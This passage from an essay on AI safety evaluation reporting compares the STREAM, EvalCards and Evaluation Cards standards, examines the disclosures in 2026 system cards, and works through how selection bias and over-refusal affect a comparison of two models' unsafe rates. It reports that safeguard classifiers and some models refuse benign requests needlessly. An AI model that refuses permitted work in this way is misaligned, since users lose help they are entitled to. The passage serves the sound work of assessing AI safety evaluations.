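Two other standards have confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a one-page summary that developers can fill in quickly. It lists the languages and input types a model was tested on, then the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each ability and safety feature. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that gathers published results automatically and marks what is missing. The system's reporting framework is based on a review of 52 papers.

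| Item | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | Yes, and whether it is the deployed one | Model name, with an update after major changes | Model name and basic facts |
| Reference model and budgets | No | No | No separate item |
| Number of candidates | No | No | No separate item |
| Rule fixed in advance | Partly, for interpreting scores | No | Partly, through preregistration |
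| Separate selection and report sets | No | No | Partly, under holdouts and contamination |
| Judge | Yes, and whether anyone checked it | No | Partly, under scoring and validation |
| Training seeds | No | No | No separate item |
| Intervals | Yes | No | No separate item |
| Over-refusal rate | No | Only if the developer lists it | No separate item |
| Scores along the run | No | No | No separate item |

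Only STREAM requires developers to say whether the tested model is the one people can use. The Evaluation Cards software merges different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", into one entry. This makes results much easier to find, but a merged entry may combine scores from different checkpoints, because "gpt-4-0613" is a dated snapshot and "gpt-4" is a general name.

None of the three has an item for the number of candidates. McCaslin and colleagues cite the study of private testing on Chatbot Arena and warn that similar problems might arise in safety reporting. But a developer could test ten versions, release the one with the most reassuring scores and still satisfy all 28 of their criteria. Ghosh and colleagues leave decisions made before and during testing to linked documents such as preregistrations, because their system can collect only what developers publish.

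EvalCards also give little information about over-refusal. Dhar and colleagues' sample card for an OLMo 2 model has one safety score, 80.6, the average of the six tests from the Tülu 3 suite. A model that refused every request would score even higher, so readers can't use the score to tell a useful, safe model from one that refuses everything.

Staufer and others proposed Audit Cards in 2025 to record the circumstances of an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues say these include the evaluators' computing resources, their access to data and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Such details would help a reader decide how far to trust a candidate count, but the cards don't supply the count itself. A 2025 checklist by Paskov and others includes registering the analysis in advance, which comes closer to a dated selection rule.

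A complete report can still describe a bad evaluation. STREAM measures only how well developers report their tests, and McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use it to judge whether a model is safe. The list above has the same limitation. If the invented developer's harmful prompts had been too easy, every entry could be accurate and the model could still be dangerous.

### What developers have disclosed

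In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report independently, then the whole team settled disagreements. Each company had a chance to comment.

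Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight were fully met. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

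Each report also included something the others lacked. Google gave confidence intervals for a test of practical virology knowledge, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores on the same test. Reed and colleagues say this suggests that developers could improve quickly by copying one another.

The virology test also shows how an unexplained choice can hide a difference between models. In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the group behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires a model to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

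Reporting across the wider field is worse. Ghosh and colleagues applied their system to 101,843 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where developers and third parties had both reported on the same thing, the developers' reports included 0.0% of these settings, compared with 16.6% for the third parties' reports.

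Second measurements are also rare. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. A gap of two or three points between two developers' self-measured scores is therefore weak evidence, and the way they chose their checkpoints could weaken it further.

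### System cards in late 2026

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. In cards from OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026, it can be hard to tell which model a score belongs to.

A safety score for "GPT-6 Sol" needs a date, because the name alone may not identify the version tested. On 22 September, OpenAI added information about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its card for GPT-6 Astra. Fifteen days later, it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to the same two models.

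Scores for older models can shift too. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores come from recent snapshots of earlier models and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. Elsewhere on its Deployment Safety Hub, OpenAI gives a similar warning and adds that the evaluations themselves vary somewhat. Retesting older models is good practice because old and new models are then tested the same way. Since scores can change between cards, readers should compare two models within one card rather than take each model's score from its own launch card.

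Even a single card can change, so anyone who quotes a score from one should note the date they read it. On the same day in September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. It also updated some of the alignment evaluations. The card's change log records both changes, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log.

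With Anthropic's models, readers also have to check the safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has stronger safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports the standard safety evaluations for Mythos. These scores describe the underlying model but not quite what most customers get, because Fable should block some harmful requests that Mythos would answer. Anthropic also says that Fable's classifiers will block some benign requests, so the scores may understate how often its users get needless refusals.

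A single system card can contain results from several versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model's behavior as an agent without the extra safeguards the company uses in production. For a simulated covert influence campaign, the company used a variant with reduced safety training. Using that variant makes sense for measuring what the model is able to do, because refusals would hide its abilities, but the result isn't a safety score for the released model.

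The Opus 5.5 card is a good example of reporting both sides of a trade-off. As an agent, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, but it refused malicious requests least often. A reader given only one of these results would think the model was simply better or simply worse than its predecessors.

Outside testers may receive yet another version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair in November. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing the stronger version is cautious when measuring a dangerous ability. But an early version's unsafe rate could be higher or lower than the released model's, because late changes can make a model refuse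 more or less.

### Checking a published comparison

Suppose developer A publishes an unsafe rate of 9% and developer B publishes 6%, each measured on its own set of 1,000 harmful prompts. A's result is for its last checkpoint, while B doesn't say how it chose its checkpoint. Neither gives an over-refusal rate.

The reader first needs to find out whether the two numbers measure the same thing. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out that labs may use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same benchmark. If the prompts, judge or safeguards differ, the published gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models until somebody runs both through the same test.

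The questions should call for a number or a yes or no, because an answer like "we selected a strong checkpoint" is true of almost any procedure.

| Missing item | What to ask the developer | What rerunning the released models can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Are the weights you tested the ones you released? | The released model's own score |
| Selection | How many checkpoints did you score, and did you choose on these prompts? | Removes selection bias, if the prompts are new |
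| Judge | Which judge did you use, and has anyone checked its labels? | Puts both models under one judge |
| Over-refusal | How many harmless prompts does the model refuse? | Measures it directly |
| Training and tuning budgets | How long was the final run, and how many runs came before it? | Nothing |
| Seeds | How much did the score vary when you repeated the training? | Nothing |

If B doesn't answer, the reader can still work out how much selection would undermine the result. Taken at face value, the gap is 3.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 5.3. The reader can calculate how much better than its true rate the best of several equal candidates is expected to look by luck. On that basis, B would have had to choose from about 1,300 candidates to explain the entire gap, which is hardly plausible. But choosing from only four would add 0.7 points to B's corrected rate and bring the lower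 end of the interval to zero.

Those figures assume that B tested each candidate on separate prompts. If B used the same prompts for all of them and the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would take about 25 candidates instead of four. B could still get that many from only two or three runs with about ten checkpoints each. So the published figures don't establish that B's model is safer, though it may well be.

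A rerun is much better than a bound. The reader writes or obtains new prompts, gives the same ones to both released models with the settings users will get, and has one judge label all the answers. For a closed model, the reader has to use the developer's interface and record the date and version. Any filters in that interface will affect the result, so the rerun measures the product and not just the weights.

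Suppose the reader does this with 1,000 new harmful prompts. A now has an unsafe rate of 9.5% and B 8.0%. Only A fails on 60 of the prompts and only B fails on 45, so the difference is 1.5 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 3.5. On 500 harmless prompts, A refuses 4% and B refuses 9%. B looked safer in the published figures, but after the rerun it is unclear which model is safer, and B refuses more than twice as many harmless requests.

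The reader should decline to rank the models on safety in any of these situations:

- Nobody can confirm which checkpoint produced a score, and nobody can rerun the model.
- The scores come from different prompts or judges, and there is no common test.
- Either over-refusal rate is missing.
- A plausible number of candidates would bring the interval to zero.
- The order changes when a second judge labels the same answers.

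To rank the methods, a reader also needs the training budgets, tuning budgets and seeds. Without them, the reader can at most rank the two models.

Leaving the two models unranked doesn't imply that they are equally safe, and a customer may still be able to choose between them. In the rerun, the intervals around both unsafe rates end below 12%. Judging by these prompts, a customer whose limit is 12% could use either model and would probably pick A because it refuses less.

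### When budgets are trade secrets

Developers may object that their budgets are trade secrets. The objection has some merit for exact step counts, dataset sizes and learning rates, which could help a rival copy a recipe or estimate its cost. But most items on the list, such as an over-refusal rate, an interval or the date of a selection rule, reveal nothing about how to train a model.

A developer can publish its budgets as ratios if it doesn't want to disclose the totals. When it compares its own method with a baseline, readers mainly need to know whether the two were treated equally, and they can learn that from a sentence such as "The new method used 1.4 times the compute of the baseline and twice as many tuning runs." Ratios are less useful for comparisons between two companies, because somebody has to see both totals to calculate them.

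A developer can also publish the number of candidates without saying what they were. "We scored 24 checkpoints from six runs" doesn't disclose the data, the loss or the settings. If the exact number seems too revealing, the developer can give a range, because selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. With a standard error of 1.5 points, selecting the best of 30 candidates instead of the best of 20 adds only about a quarter of a point to the expected bias.

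The remaining option is for an outsider to see the details and vouch for them. STREAM allows this for sensitive information. A developer loses no marks for leaving something out if an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, provides a statement about it and the developer's report confirms that the party received the information. Reed and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for testing methods that are commercially valuable or could help attackers.

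In a useful statement about preference tuning, the outsider might report reading the training logs, counting 24 scored checkpoints, confirming that the selection rule was set before the first run, and matching the tested weights to the released ones. A reader learns almost nothing from a general statement such as "We reviewed the developer's process and found it sound."

An attestation also depends on what the developer shows the outsider. A company could hand over the logs of six runs and leave out another forty. The outsider can make such omissions harder by comparing the listed runs with the developer's records of total computing time, or by having the training software record every run in a log the developer can't edit. Readers can also reasonably ask who pays the outsider and whether it can publish an unfavourable finding.

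A developer that refuses all of these options can still say that its released model is safe, and outsiders can test that claim on new prompts. But it can't expect anyone to accept that its method is better than a rival's, because it has withheld the records that contain the evidence.
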